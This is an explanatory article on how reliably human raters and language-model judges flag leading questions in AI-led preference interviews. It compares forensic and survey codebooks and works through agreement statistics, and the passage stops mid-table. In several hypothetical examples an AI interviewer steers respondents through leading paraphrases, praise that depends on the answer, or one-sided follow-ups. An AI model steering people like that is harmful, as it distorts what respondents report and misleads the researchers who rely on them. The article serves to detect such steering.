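# How reliable are human and language-model ratings of leading questions in elicitation interviews?

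## Why interview transcripts are rated for leading questions

An elicitation interview is a conversation meant to find out what a person wants, prefers or values. Market researchers, pollsters and social scientists have long used such interviews, but mostly with small numbers of people, because skilled interviewers are expensive. In the past few years, some have used a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, as the interviewer. The model asks a question and bases each follow-up on the respondent's last answer. Afterward, a researcher or another model uses the transcript to summarize the person's preferences.

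### How a model conducts the interview

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes a simple system for interviews conducted by a language model. The researcher writes a system prompt, which contains the topic, an outline and rules for how to ask questions. Respondents never see this prompt. Every respondent gets the same opening question, and the model generates the wording of the later ones. After each answer, the software sends the model the prompt and the whole conversation so far, and the model returns the next question. This repeats until the outline is covered or the respondent wants to stop. One week before the 2024 French legislative election, Geiecke and Jaravel used the system to ask 422 voters about their political preferences and the reasons behind them.

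A far larger use comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, conducted in one week of December 2025 by a version of Claude set up as an interviewer. The interviewer asked everyone a set list of questions, including what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude-based classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) then assigned each person one primary want, such as "time freedom" or "financial independence". According to Anthropic, the findings help shape how it builds Claude, so a mistake in the recorded wants could also affect Claude's development.

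In both systems, people decide part of the wording in advance and leave the rest to the model. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewing platform built around this division. The designer writes the main questions and can have the system ask them word for word. During the conversation, the model generates or rewords follow-ups, called probes, based on the respondent's last answer. The research team can review the main questions before the interview, but nobody on the team reads a probe before the respondent does.

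Researchers try to control the probes through the system prompt. Geiecke and Jaravel tell the model to proceed in a "non-directive and non-leading way", never to suggest possible answers, and never to assume that the respondent holds a particular view. But the model may not follow these instructions. Geiecke and Jaravel note that current models have difficulty consistently following a much simpler rule in the same prompt, to ask only one question per message, so someone still has to check what the model asked.

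### Two questions about an empty lot

Suppose a city uses a model to ask residents about an empty lot on Mill Street. One resident gets the question "What would you like the city to do with the lot?" Another gets "Wouldn't it be a shame to lose the lot to one more parking garage?" Both say they would like a park, and the city's summary counts two residents in favor of a park.

The reply to the neutral question is better evidence of what the resident thinks, because the leading question contains an opinion about the garage and makes it easy to agree. Her reply to the leading question would read the same in the transcript whether she had wanted a park for years, had no opinion until the model asked and then formed one from the question's wording, or wanted the garage but was too polite or too hurried to argue.

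If the model had asked whether the lot has a fence, someone could check the answer by going to look. Answers about behavior can sometimes be checked too. In the post that introduced its interviewing tool, Anthropic (2025) compared professionals' accounts of how they use AI with data on how people use Claude, though the comparison was rough because the two groups may have differed. But there is no comparable record of what a resident wants for Mill Street.

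One way to check what people say in an interview is to compare it with what they later choose. In work that Geiecke and Jaravel discuss, the economists Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland compared the content of AI-led interviews about the stock market with choices that the same respondents made in a survey eight months later. Such a comparison is a good way to detect statements that people don't act on. It helps less with leading questions, because an interviewer who shifts a respondent's preference may also shift the later choice. Choices also depend on prices, habit and what is on offer, so they are an imperfect guide to preferences even without an interview.

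Asking respondents to confirm the result has much the same problem. Geiecke and Jaravel have their model end the main part of the interview by asking respondents to rate, on a four-point scale, how well the conversation summarizes their views. This can catch a garbled interview, but a resident who came to favor the park halfway through would honestly say that the interview described her views very well.

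Some respondents may not even have had a settled preference before the interview. Anthropic reports that many began by talking about productivity, but moved on to other wishes when the interviewer asked what realizing their vision would enable for them. For example, a wish to automate e-mail gave way to a wish for more time with family. Anthropic treats the later answer as the underlying desire, which is probably right for many people. But the interviewer's question assumes there is a deeper reason behind the first wish, so a person may supply one whether or not they had it before, and the transcript is consistent with both possibilities.

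### Raters, judges and the codebook

Researchers who cannot verify an answer can still inspect the question, because the transcript records it in full. They look for leading questions, which are roughly turns in which the interviewer suggests an answer, assumes something that nobody has established, or otherwise pushes the respondent toward one response. A flag is a decision that a given turn is leading.

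Human raters and language-model judges flag leading questions using a codebook, which contains definitions, examples and rules for deciding hard cases. Judging is a separate task from interviewing, even where the same model could do both.

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) gave two research assistants the interviewers' guidelines, with lists of desirable and undesirable behavior, and had both check every interviewer turn for violations. The guidelines covered more than leading questions, but the procedure is the usual one for human rating.

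A sample conversation printed by Wuttke and colleagues shows why raters need a rule for paraphrases. A respondent says a good thing about democracy is that it is less corrupt than in other countries, and mentions the recent election in Russia. The AI interviewer restates this as appreciation for a less corrupt system, in contrast with "less transparent elections elsewhere", and then asks about democracy's bad sides. Its guidelines told it to restate answers now and then to show that it was listening, but the respondent had not used the word "transparent". Without a shared rule, one rater might accept this as a fair paraphrase, while another, using a different definition of a leading question, might object that the interviewer added its own idea.

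Human rating is also slow. A person who spent ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 80,508 interviews would need more than 13,000 hours, and a second rater would need as many again, so researchers are interested in using language models as judges. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a testing environment for AI interviewers and gave three experienced qualitative researchers and a language model the same excerpts and scoring rules. Their judge reads ten turns at a time and marks each of the interviewer's utterances as leading or not. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) instead give the judge a full transcript and a single question to evaluate. A judge that sees only ten turns can mistakenly mark a question as leading because it can't see that the respondent raised the same idea twenty turns earlier.

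Flagging a question as leading describes how it functions in the transcript and does not by itself show that it caused harm. Ivey and colleagues point out that some styles of interviewing use leading questions on purpose, and they use their counts to describe the interviewer's behavior without prescribing one ideal style. There is also no consensus on what an evaluation of AI-led interviews should measure, according to Gårdhus and colleagues.

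### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose the city announces that "validated ratings show the interviewer steered residents toward a park." That sentence bundles together three claims:

- Raters agree with one another. Two people who apply the codebook separately to the same transcripts flag largely the same turns.
- A judge agrees with the raters. The language model flags largely the turns that people flag.
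- Flagged questions change what people prefer. Residents who hear them end up wanting something different from what they would otherwise have wanted.

Researchers can test the claims about agreement with transcripts, some raters and a judge, without contacting the respondents again. To test whether flagged questions change preferences, they must measure what respondents want separately from the ratings, either by planning ahead or by going back to the respondents. This is slower and costs more, which is probably one reason why evidence of agreement is so often used in place of evidence of effect.

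Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same turns agree. Predictive validity is how well ratings forecast a separately measured outcome. Here the outcome is preference change, the shift in a respondent's stated preference from before the interview to after it, beyond the shift in a comparison group. Raters can agree perfectly even if their ratings don't predict this change. Ivey and colleagues use "predictive validity" to mean whether interviews with simulated participants forecast how an AI interviewer will perform with human ones. Predictive validity in their sense would not show whether leading questions change respondents' preferences.

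Raters can agree on which questions are leading even when those questions don't change residents' preferences. Suppose the Mill Street codebook has a single rule: flag every question that begins with "Wouldn't it", "Don't you think" or "Surely". Two raters and the judge all flag the same turns, because the rule leaves no room for interpretation. Now suppose the city also had residents rank their options for the lot before and after the interview. Of 100 residents who were asked a flagged question, 10 moved toward the park, the same number as among 100 similar residents who weren't asked one. The residents noticed the push and ignored it, so the flags don't help predict whose preferences changed.

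Something else in those interviews may still have influenced the answers. The model might have restated a hesitant "maybe some trees" as "so green space matters a lot to you" before asking its next question, and this codebook has no rule for that. Or it might have asked about the pleasures of a park first and the cost last. Anthropic acknowledges a possible order effect in its own study, where the interview asked about hopes before concerns and may have led people to dwell on the positive. Raters could find every question in such a sequence neutral. A judge trained or prompted to match the raters would then miss the effect of the order too, and its close agreement with them would look like a success.

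Reliability still matters. If two raters use the same codebook and only one flags a turn, they cannot both be correctly identifying the questions that change people's preferences. When such disagreements are common, the flags contain a lot of random error, which limits how well they can predict a change in preferences. Even when raters agree, the flags may not predict one.

Flags for leading questions can also predict which residents change their minds even when the flagged questions didn't cause the change. An adaptive interviewer chooses its questions in response to the answers, and it may press hardest on residents who sound undecided. Undecided people are also the most likely to shift by the end of a long conversation, whatever they are asked. Predictive validity therefore doesn't establish that the questions caused the change. Showing that requires comparing people who were alike before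 they heard the questions.

The evidence that a user of ratings needs depends on the decision. An engineer checking whether a new system prompt has stopped the model from suggesting answers needs only a sensible codebook and reliable flags, because the question is about the model's behavior. A city council deciding whether to throw out the answers of everyone who was asked a leading question is making a judgment about the residents, so it needs evidence that the questions influenced their answers.

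## What counts as a leading question

Few people would dispute that "Wouldn't it be a shame to lose the lot to one more parking garage?" is a leading question. They are more likely to disagree about an open question that takes something for granted, or a list of options that all point the same way. Forensic interviewers, who question possible victims and witnesses for the police and the courts, have written definitions for such cases. So have survey designers, who check questions before anyone answers them. The definitions differ in what a rater must look at, so two careful raters can disagree because they use different ones.

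### Forensic interviewing

Much forensic research concerns children. Investigators often have no independent way to tell whether a child remembers a detail or picked it up from a question, so training materials sort questions by how much information the interviewer puts into them.

The National Children's Advocacy Center's *Interviewer Responses, Prompts, and Question Types* (2019), a three-page sheet for training interviewers, classifies the questions they ask children. Open-ended questions, such as "Tell me more", let children answer in their own words. Some are cued, meaning that the interviewer asks for more about something the child has mentioned. Detail questions begin with words like "who" or "where". Option-posing questions contain the possible answers, either yes and no or a list. A question that introduces information includes something the child hasn't mentioned, as in "Did something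 happen at Papa Tony's house?" A suggestive question introduces "too much information" or seems to imply an answer. Tag questions, which end a statement with a request for agreement ("didn't you?"), count as suggestive.

Two questions that both call for a yes or a no can fall into different categories. The sheet gives "Was your brother in the room when you were spanked?" as an example of an ordinary yes/no question and "Has your mother been locking you in your room at night?" as an example of a suggestive one. The difference probably lies in what the child has already reported, since "when you were spanked" sounds like a reference to an earlier answer and the locked room doesn't. But the sheet has no rule for how much new information makes a question suggestive, so each rater has to decide.

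Baugerud, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers*, relied much more on grammar. They had 68 professionals question a virtual child whose answers came from a language model, and then coded the 1,358 questions. They put each question into exactly one of four categories: recall-based, option-posing, leading, and "do you know" or "do you remember" questions. Their leading category consists of tag questions and statement questions. A statement question is phrased as a remark, as in "I wonder what made his hands all wet?"

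The "do you remember" category exists because a question's form can differ from its purpose. "Do you remember what he did next?" is literally a yes/no question, but the interviewer wants to hear what he did next. According to Baugerud and colleagues, interviewers often mistake such questions for open ones.

The Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing* sorts questions into open-ended, wh- and closed, and adds that a question of any type can be leading if it includes "information not previously provided by the child". This differs from Baugerud and colleagues' scheme, in which leading is a type of its own, so a question can't be both option-posing and leading.

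Suppose an interviewer asks "Was the car red or blue?" and the child hasn't mentioned a car. The question is option-posing and not counted as leading under the four-category scheme, but it is both closed and leading under the Canadian definition. Two research teams could therefore report different shares of leading questions for the same transcripts. The Department of Justice Canada warns that terms for question types vary across research literatures and guidance documents.

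### Surveys have no code called "leading"

Survey designers often check a draft questionnaire against a manual. *Question Appraisal System QAS-99* (Willis and Lessler, 1999) is a widely used one. For every draft question, a reviewer marks yes or no for each of 27 problem codes and writes a note to explain each yes. Two of the codes come close to "leading", though none has that name.

Code 4a covers "inappropriate assumptions" about the respondent or their living situation. One of the manual's examples is a question that assumes people who see a doctor have a health problem, although some go only for checkups. Willis and Lessler suggest first asking why the person went.

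Code 6c applies when the question implies a socially acceptable response. The manual's example is "Do you agree that cigarette smoking can cause cancer?" The suggested fix is to present the claim as a statement and let people agree, disagree or have no opinion. Answer options can cause the same problem, even when the question is worded neutrally. If a survey asks how many hours of television people watch and offers a few ranges, the ranges affect what people report.

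A question can suggest an answer without implying that it is more "socially acceptable" than the others. "You'd rather have the bench by the north wall, wouldn't you?" is an example. A reviewer who goes by the short label on the coding form might let it pass. The manual's fuller rule covers phrasing which implies that one answer is "preferable to other alternatives", so a reviewer who follows that rule would probably flag it.

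Codes 7f and 5b also matter for interviews about preferences. Code 7f covers missing answer options. Code 5b covers attitudes that the respondent may never have formed. For example, Willis and Lessler point out that people will readily rate their congressmen's performance without knowing who their congressmen are.

Survey researchers also expect different kinds of harm from the two codes closest to "leading". To test whether language models can apply the manual, *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) grouped the manual's codes by the harm each problem is likely to do. It put an implied acceptable answer under the risk of bias. It put inappropriate assumptions under the risk of missing answers, because a person may skip a question that doesn't seem to apply. Skipping is easy on a paper form but more awkward in a conversation, where a respondent who meets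 a false assumption has to correct the interviewer or go along with it. A false assumption is therefore probably more likely to bias the answer in an interview than on paper.

The manual also has a different purpose from a codebook for transcripts. Willis and Lessler tell reviewers to be strict, to err on the side of finding a problem, and not to worry much about which code fits best. This makes sense for a draft, where a false alarm takes only a few minutes of rewriting. In a transcript, the resident has already answered the question, so nobody can rewrite it, and a false alarm might lead the city to throw her answer away.

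### Definitions written for AI interviewers

In their testing environment, Ivey and colleagues define a question as leading if its phrasing suggests "a desired or expected answer", if it embeds an assumption, or if it would "otherwise steer the participant toward a particular response". The label doesn't record which of these criteria applied. The third covers cases that the other two miss, but the definition includes no examples, so raters must decide for themselves which questions meet it.

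The definition ends with "Open or neutral questions are not leading," which is hard to reconcile with the part about assumptions. "What do you value most about having a park there?" is open, but it assumes that the respondent wants a park. Under this definition, one rater could mark the question as leading because of the assumption, and another could mark it as not leading because it is open.

Ivey and colleagues define unclear questions more specifically than leading ones. They count a question as unclear only if "a reasonably attentive participant" would have trouble with it, and they instruct the judge to go by the wording and ignore the participant's reply. Their definition of a leading question has no such instruction. If the model suggests a park and the resident answers that she would rather have the garage, one rater might conclude that the question left her free to answer. Another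 might still flag it because the model pushed for the park and she resisted.

Other researchers who code AI interviewers have no category for leading questions. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) coded all 428 of a voice-based model's turns in 15 interviews. Their seven codes include open questions, probes for more detail, acknowledgments and restatements of what the participant said. A leading question would be coded as one of the seven, so readers could not identify it from the results.

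Zhang and colleagues also gave each turn only one label. They coded any turn with two or more questions as "stacked", whatever the questions were for, and this applied to 66 of the 230 turns that contained a question. If their codebook had included a leading category, they would have needed a rule for turns that were both stacked and leading. A simple solution is to code each question separately or allow more than one label per turn.

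### Form, content and effect

Some of these definitions are based on the question's grammatical form, some on whether it contains anything new to the conversation, and some on its likely effect.

A rater can judge grammatical form from the question alone. Even a simple program could find most tag questions, but some are harmless, such as "You live on Mill Street, don't you?"

A judge needs all the earlier turns to tell whether content is new, so a ten-turn excerpt can be misleading. The judge also needs a rule for paraphrases. The National Children's Advocacy Center distinguishes a reflection, which repeats the child's exact words, from a paraphrase, which gives the most relevant information in different words. A codebook could exempt only reflections or also exempt fair paraphrases.

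Raters of interviews have to decide whether a question assumes something and, if it does, whether the interviewee has already expressed it. Rajan, Graesser and colleagues divide the work on survey questions in a similar way. Their program uses local features of the wording to detect presuppositions, meaning the things a question takes as given, and a survey methodologist then determines whether each one is valid. In an interview, the question "What do you value most about having a park there?" takes as given that the resident wants a park. A rater can see this from the wording but has to read the earlier turns to check whether the resident has expressed that wish.

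Definitions based on likely effect, such as the survey manual's rule about implied answers or the part of Ivey and colleagues' definition about steering, require the rater to imagine how a person would react. The rater can often do this from the question alone, but sometimes needs to know what was said before it. For example, "And what about the garage?" is neutral on its own but pointed after five minutes of praise for parks.

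The reaction to a question also depends on who is asked. Ivey and colleagues instructed their simulated participants with poor memories to often accept a detail that a question presupposes, and those who know the subject well to correct a false premise. Real respondents presumably vary in similar ways, so a rater who judges a question by its effect is guessing how a typical person would react.

### One interview under three schemes

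Suppose a model interviews a resident about what she would value in the lot on Mill Street. She answers the first question by saying that somewhere to sit might be nice. When the model asks for more, she explains that her mother gets tired walking home from the shops and could rest there. She answers "yes" to the third question and "I suppose so" to the fourth. She picks trees in response to the fifth and mentions shade in response to the sixth.

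The table shows how raters would label the model's six turns. The column on form uses Baugerud and colleagues' four categories, the column on new content uses the Department of Justice Canada's definition, and the last column uses Ivey and colleagues' three-part definition. The labels follow the written wording, and coders trained on a scheme might label some turns differently.

| The model's turn | By form | By new content | By the three-part definition |
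|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "What would you like the city to do with the lot?" | Not leading (recall-based) | Not leading, if the announced topic is exempt | Not leading |
| 2. "You mentioned somewhere to sit. Tell me more about that." | Not leading (recall-based) | Not leading | Not leading |
| 3. "You want somewhere for your mother to sit, don't you?" | Leading (tag question) | Not leading (she has just said so) | Leading (the expected answer is yes) |
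| 4. "So a quiet green space near home matters to your family?" | Leading (statement question) | Leading (she mentioned neither quiet nor green space) | Leading (embeds an assumption) |
| 5. "Would you prefer trees, a flower garden or a lawn?" | Not leading (option-posing) | Leading (all three options are new) | Leading (every option belongs in a park) |
| 6. "What do you value most about having a park there?" | Not leading (recall-based) | Leading (she has not asked for a park) | Unclear (embeds an assumption, but is open) |

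A rater who judges questions by their form flags turns 3 and 4, while one who looks for new content flags turns 4, 5 and 6. Both have applied their codebooks correctly, yet turn 4 is the only one they both flag. More training would not increase their agreement, because their codebooks define leading questions differently.

The tag question in turn 3 pushes the resident to agree, but only with something she had already volunteered, so it probably does little harm. It would do more harm if she had only mentioned that her mother gets tired and the model had been the first to mention the seat.

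The summary in turn 4 is leading under all three schemes, but not for the same reason. A rater who judges by form would also flag an accurate summary, such as "So you'd like somewhere your mother can rest?", because it is also a statement question. The National Children's Advocacy Center's training sheet lists summaries as facilitators, along with nodding and "uh-huh". Summaries are supposed to review what the child has reported, and the sheet has no separate category for those that go beyond it. A rater who classified turn 4 only as a summary would therefore fail to flag the most consequential turn in the interview.

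The list in turn 5 is incomplete, so a resident who wants a garage, or just a bench on bare pavement, has nothing to choose. A survey reviewer could record this under code 7f. Adding "or something else" would help, and forensic interviewers sometimes do this, but it may not be enough. The Department of Justice Canada describes research in which preschool children answered factual questions of this kind. When "something else" was the correct choice, they picked it only about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. Adults talking about their own wishes may well do better, but a codebook shouldn't treat the phrase as a guaranteed fix.

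Turn 6 also shows a gap in the content rule. The resident never asked for a park, but she did answer "I suppose so" to the green space and chose trees from the list. A lenient rater could say that she has by now provided the idea. If so, an interviewer can suggest something, get a polite yes, and then build on it with questions that no longer count as leading. A codebook can prevent this by requiring that the respondent raised the idea herself, or at least added something of her own to it beyond agreeing.

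The opening question needs a rule as well. Read literally, the content definition makes almost any first question leading, because the respondent hasn't said anything yet. Raters would presumably make an exception, but it is better to write it down. The exception should cover only the topic the respondent knows she came to discuss.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes/no code doesn't record which answer the question favors. Suppose the city tries out two versions of its interviewer. The first asks four leading questions per interview, all favoring the park. The second also asks four, two favoring the park and two the garage. If leading questions influence people at all, the first version should produce more support for the park, while the effects in the second may partly cancel out. With a yes/no code, raters would report four leading questions per interview for both. The simplest remedy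 is to have raters write the favored answer next to each flag, or note that they can't tell.

A yes-or-no flag also doesn't record how strongly a question leads. "Would trees be nice there?" hints at an answer, while "Everyone else on the street has asked for trees, so you'd want them too, wouldn't you?" puts real pressure on the respondent, yet each counts as one flag. The National Children's Advocacy Center makes a similar rough distinction between questions that introduce information and suggestive ones, but doesn't define the boundary. A scale with several levels would record more information, but raters would then have to agree on the level as well. The written notes that Willis and Lessler require for every yes are an easier option, since they let a researcher sort the flags by strength later.

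Steering that builds up over several turns is harder to capture, because no single turn has to be leading. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the model's acknowledgments in their transcripts were often evaluative, which they say their codebook doesn't capture. Acknowledgments on their own made up 27 percent of all turns. Under Ivey and colleagues' scheme, a remark like "What a lovely idea" would count as support and rapport, which they measure separately, and a rater would probably not flag it as a leading question. The remark is fine if the model says it to everyone. But if residents hear "What a lovely idea" when they mention trees and "Okay" when they mention parking, they may soon notice which answers get praise.

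In the forensic literature, support is non-contingent if the interviewer gives it throughout, whatever the child says. The Department of Justice Canada reports that such support is unlikely to have negative effects, and advises interviewers to praise effort and not the content of answers. For a transcript of an AI-led interview, a rater could list each approving remark with the answer before it and check whether approval depends on the answer. This judgment covers the whole interview, so it needs its own line in the codebook.

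The choice of follow-ups can have a similar effect. According to the National Children's Advocacy Center's training sheet, the child supplies the topic of a cued question but the interviewer selects the focus. If a resident mentions both shade and parking, and the model asks for more about shade each time, the transcript will contain a lot about shade and very little about parking, even though every probe is neutral and uses her own words. A summary based on that transcript will probably understate how much she cares about parking, even if her preference never changed.

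### When leading questions are legitimate

The codes described so far treat pushing respondents toward an answer as a fault, but not all interviewers do. *From Doxastic to Epistemic* (2020), by Astrid Berner-Rodoreda and colleagues, compares styles of qualitative interviewing. In a doxastic interview (from the Greek for "opinion"), the interviewer tries to bring out what respondents already think and interferes as little as possible. An epistemic interview (from the Greek for "knowledge") is more like a joint inquiry, in which the interviewer may question respondents' reasons and expect them to defend those reasons. Ivey and colleagues allow for deliberate leading questions in epistemic styles, and add that more doxastic styles may discourage them.

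Challenging people about their preferences can be useful. Suppose the resident says she wants trees, and the model replies, "Trees would take up the spaces where your visitors park. Would you still want them?" A rater who goes by content would flag the question because it introduces parking. But if she still wants the trees, the city learns that she wants them even if her visitors lose their parking, and if she changes her mind, it learns that her preference depended on not having considered parking. An open question might not have revealed this.

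The objection is that the interviewer decides which drawbacks to raise. A model that tells everyone who wants trees that they would lose parking, but never mentions the price of a garage, will make the garage look more popular than it is. The resident may also have given up on the trees because the model seemed to disapprove of them, rather than because they weighed the loss of parking. And if the city wanted to know what residents currently think, a preference formed during the interview is the wrong thing to measure, however well considered.

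Even forensic interviewers, who have strong reasons to avoid suggestion, sometimes allow it. The Department of Justice Canada considers closed questions the least desirable type but accepts that interviewers may need them to verify information. Its example begins "I heard you told your mom something bad happened," which introduces information from outside the interview.

A codebook should therefore state what the interview is for before it defines a leading question. Raters can treat each flag as a probable fault in a doxastic interview, but in an epistemic one they need a way to distinguish a fair challenge from pressure to give a particular answer. The wording can help, since "Would you still want them?" leaves both answers open, whereas "You wouldn't still want them, would you?" shows which one the interviewer expects. Raters should also compare transcripts from residents with opposing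 views, because only then can they check whether both sides got equally hard questions. If raters also mark the respondent's last answer before the challenge, the city can report separately what residents wanted before and after it.

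## From transcript to agreement score

Two teams can apply the same codebook to the same interviews and publish very different agreement scores. Part of the difference comes from how they prepare the transcripts and instruct the raters, and part comes from the formula they use to calculate agreement.

### Dividing the transcript

Raters need to know whether they are labeling questions, turns or longer excerpts. Suppose the city's interviewer writes, "A bench would help your mother, wouldn't it? And don't you think shade matters too?" One rater finds only the bench question leading, and the other finds only the shade question leading. They disagree twice if they label each question, but they appear to agree if they label the whole turn, because both flag it.

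Larger units hide more of these disagreements. They also raise the base rate, the share of units that are leading. If 5 percent of questions are leading and they occur at random, about 23 percent of excerpts with five questions contain at least one. Some agreement scores change with the base rate even when the raters' skill stays the same.

To check their judge, Ivey and colleagues had three raters each rate 100 excerpts, half from interviews with people and half from simulations. The raters made 1,800 judgments in total, or six per rater for each excerpt. The team was checking six measures, so each rater may have given one answer about leading questions per excerpt, such as a count. If they gave counts, two raters could report the same number but have counted different questions.

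Hagsand, Zajac and colleagues (2022), in *Police–suspect interactions and confession rates*, coded Swedish police interrogations about minor drug and alcohol offenses. Each unit was an officer's question or statement together with the suspect's reply, which suits question-and-answer records. In the first of their two studies, coders recorded the type of question only if the unit contained no interrogation technique, such as confronting the suspect with evidence. A rule like this can turn one disagreement into two, because if only one coder sees a technique, only the other records a question type. In the second study, coders could record both a technique and a question type for the same unit.

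### How much of the conversation raters see

*Children’s Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations* (Johnson, Grung and colleagues, 2025) studied police interviews with 256 Norwegian preschoolers. Its coders treated "So he hit you" as neutral if the child had just said "and then he hit me". A rater who couldn't see the child's remark would probably call the same words suggestive.

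Raters who see only a short excerpt may therefore agree with each other and both be wrong. Showing more of the conversation can increase agreement by settling some disputes about who raised an idea first, but it can also reduce agreement, because one rater may remember a remark from forty turns back that the other has forgotten. The team should give the same amount of context to every rater and to any judge it plans to compare them with.

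### Hiding the answer

Ideally, a rater sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply. Suppose the model asks two residents, neither of whom has mentioned shade, "Would shade matter to you?" One answers, "Oh, yes, I hadn't thought of that. Shade would be wonderful." The other answers, "Not really." A rater who reads the replies may flag the question in the first interview, because the resident took up the interviewer's suggestion, but consider the same question harmless in the second.

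Agreement goes down if only one rater reacts to the replies in this way. It goes up if both do, but they are then partly rating the residents rather than just the questions. More seriously, when the city later tests whether flagged questions predict a change in preferences, it will probably find a link, because the raters used signs of a change to decide which questions to flag.

Hiding replies is awkward because each reply is also context for the next question. Software can reveal the transcript step by step, so that the rater labels each question before seeing the reply and can't change the label afterward. This isn't perfect, because after ten questions the rater knows how easily the resident agrees with things. To find out how much the replies matter, a team could show them to half of its raters and compare the two groups' flags.

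### Hiding the study condition

If the city is testing a new system prompt, raters who know which transcripts came from the old one may look harder for faults in them. If both raters expect the old prompt to do worse, they can agree more often without either being more accurate.

Transcripts sometimes reveal which study group an interviewee belongs to. *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* (Brown, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) compared interviews with children who did and did not have intellectual disabilities. The lead rater knew each child's group when coding the answers, because the children were mostly grouped by school and the team couldn't remove the school from the transcripts. A colleague who didn't know the groups coded 10 percent of the interviews as a check. Such a check is most useful if the team calculates agreement separately for each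 group, since an overall score can hide a bias that affects only one of them.

Transcripts of AI-led interviews can reveal the condition too, for example if the new prompt always opens with a different question. Removing the labels and shuffling the transcripts helps a little. Ivey and colleagues did this when they asked raters how realistic the participants in their excerpts seemed. The raters knew that some participants were simulated but not which ones.

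### Training raters and double-coding a sample

Training raises agreement by giving raters a shared understanding of the codebook. It can also raise agreement less usefully, if raters settle hard cases by unwritten conventions. They will then agree with each other, but a new rater who has only the codebook won't agree with them. A team can prevent this by adding each decision to the codebook.

Raters should practice on transcripts that don't count toward the final score, because otherwise the score includes cases they have already discussed. Johnson and colleagues trained their two raters on a separate set until they reached 90 percent agreement on the types of questions and answers. That target is reasonable when raters choose among several fairly common types, but it would be far too easy for leading questions alone. If 5 percent of questions are leading, a trainee who never flags anything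 agrees with a perfect rater 95 percent of the time.

Rating is slow, so studies usually have two raters independently label only part of the material. Johnson and colleagues had both raters code 30 percent of the interviews and divided the rest between them. This works if the shared interviews are typical and the raters stay careful on the ones nobody will check. Raters' standards may also drift over several weeks. To detect this, Brown and colleagues had their lead rater code some of the interviews a second time.

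For a rare code, the number of flags in the double-coded sample matters more than the percentage of transcripts it covers. In their second study, Hagsand and colleagues found an average of 0.11 leading questions per interrogation, or about 11 in all 97 interrogations. The coders double-coded 27 of these interrogations for interrogation techniques. A sample of that size would contain about three leading questions, which is too few to show whether two people can recognize one.

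### Combining the labels

Once the raters have finished, the team needs a single label for each question. Brown and colleagues' coders settled some of their differences by discussion. Discussion can correct mistakes, but a confident rater may also persuade a hesitant one, so the team has to calculate agreement from the labels the raters gave before they talked.

With three raters, a team can instead take the median, which for a yes/no flag is the same as the majority. Ivey and colleagues compared the median rating with their judge's rating. Three of them had used this method in *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), which studied interview answers using 2,400 human judgments of 100 excerpts.

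Taking the median removes some of the raters' errors, which affects any comparison with a judge. Suppose three raters and a judge each label 80 percent of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority of the raters is correct about 90 percent of the time. The judge agrees with the majority on 74 percent of questions, while any two raters agree with each other on only 68 percent. The judge therefore looks better than the raters, although it is only as accurate as each of them. A fairer comparison would compare both the judge and each rater with the combined label of the other raters.

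Taking the majority rating also discards every flag that only one rater gave. Some of these are mistakes, but others may be subtle leading questions that the most attentive rater noticed.

### Five measures of agreement

Suppose two raters label 1,000 questions from the Mill Street interviews. Each flags 50, and they both flag 30 of the same ones.

| | Second rater flags | Second rater does not flag | Total |
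|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 30 (*a*) | 20 (*b*) | 50 |
| First rater does not flag | 20 (*c*) | 930 (*d*) | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 (*N*) |

**Percentage agreement** is the share of questions with the same label from both raters:

(*a* + *d*) / *N* = 960 / 1,000 = 96 percent

This is easy to understand, but nearly all of the agreement is about questions that neither rater flagged.

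**Cohen's kappa** corrects for agreement by chance. If *P*o is the observed agreement and *P*e the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

To find *P*e, we imagine that each rater flags questions at random but keeps the same overall rate. With *p*1 and *p*2 as the two raters' rates,

*P*e = *p*1*p*2 + (1 − *p*1)(1 − *p*2) = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905

Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. Random flagging would produce 90.5 percent agreement, and the raters' 96 percent is about 58 percent of the way from there to perfect agreement.

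**Krippendorff's alpha** uses disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − *D*o / *D*e

Here *D*o is the observed disagreement and *D*e the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the questions. For two raters and a yes/no flag, *D*o is the share of questions on which they differ. If the *n* labels from both raters include *n*1 flags and *n*0 non-flags,

*D*e = 2*n*1*n*0 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

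In the example, *n* is 2,000, with 100 flags and 1,900 non-flags. *D*o is 0.04 and *D*e is about 0.095, so alpha is about 0.58. Alpha is usually close to kappa when two raters flag at similar rates. It also works with more than two raters, missing labels and rating scales.

**Gwet's AC1**, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. If *q* is the average of the two raters' flagging rates,

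*P*e = 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

AC1 is then (0.96 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.96. AC1 is based on the idea that raters guess only on hard cases. When nearly all the labels are the same, most cases count as easy, so the correction for chance agreement is small.

**Positive agreement** leaves out the questions that neither rater flagged:

2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) = 60 / 100 = 0.60

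If one rater flagged a question, there is a 60 percent chance that the other did too. This is the most useful figure for a city that wants to set aside answers to leading questions. The city would set aside 50 answers using either rater's flags, but 20 of the 50 would differ depending on which rater it used.

### Why the base rate matters

Now suppose the raters label another 1,000 questions, of which each flags 500. They again give the same label to 96 percent.

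| Measure | Each flags 50 | Each flags 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 | 0.92 |
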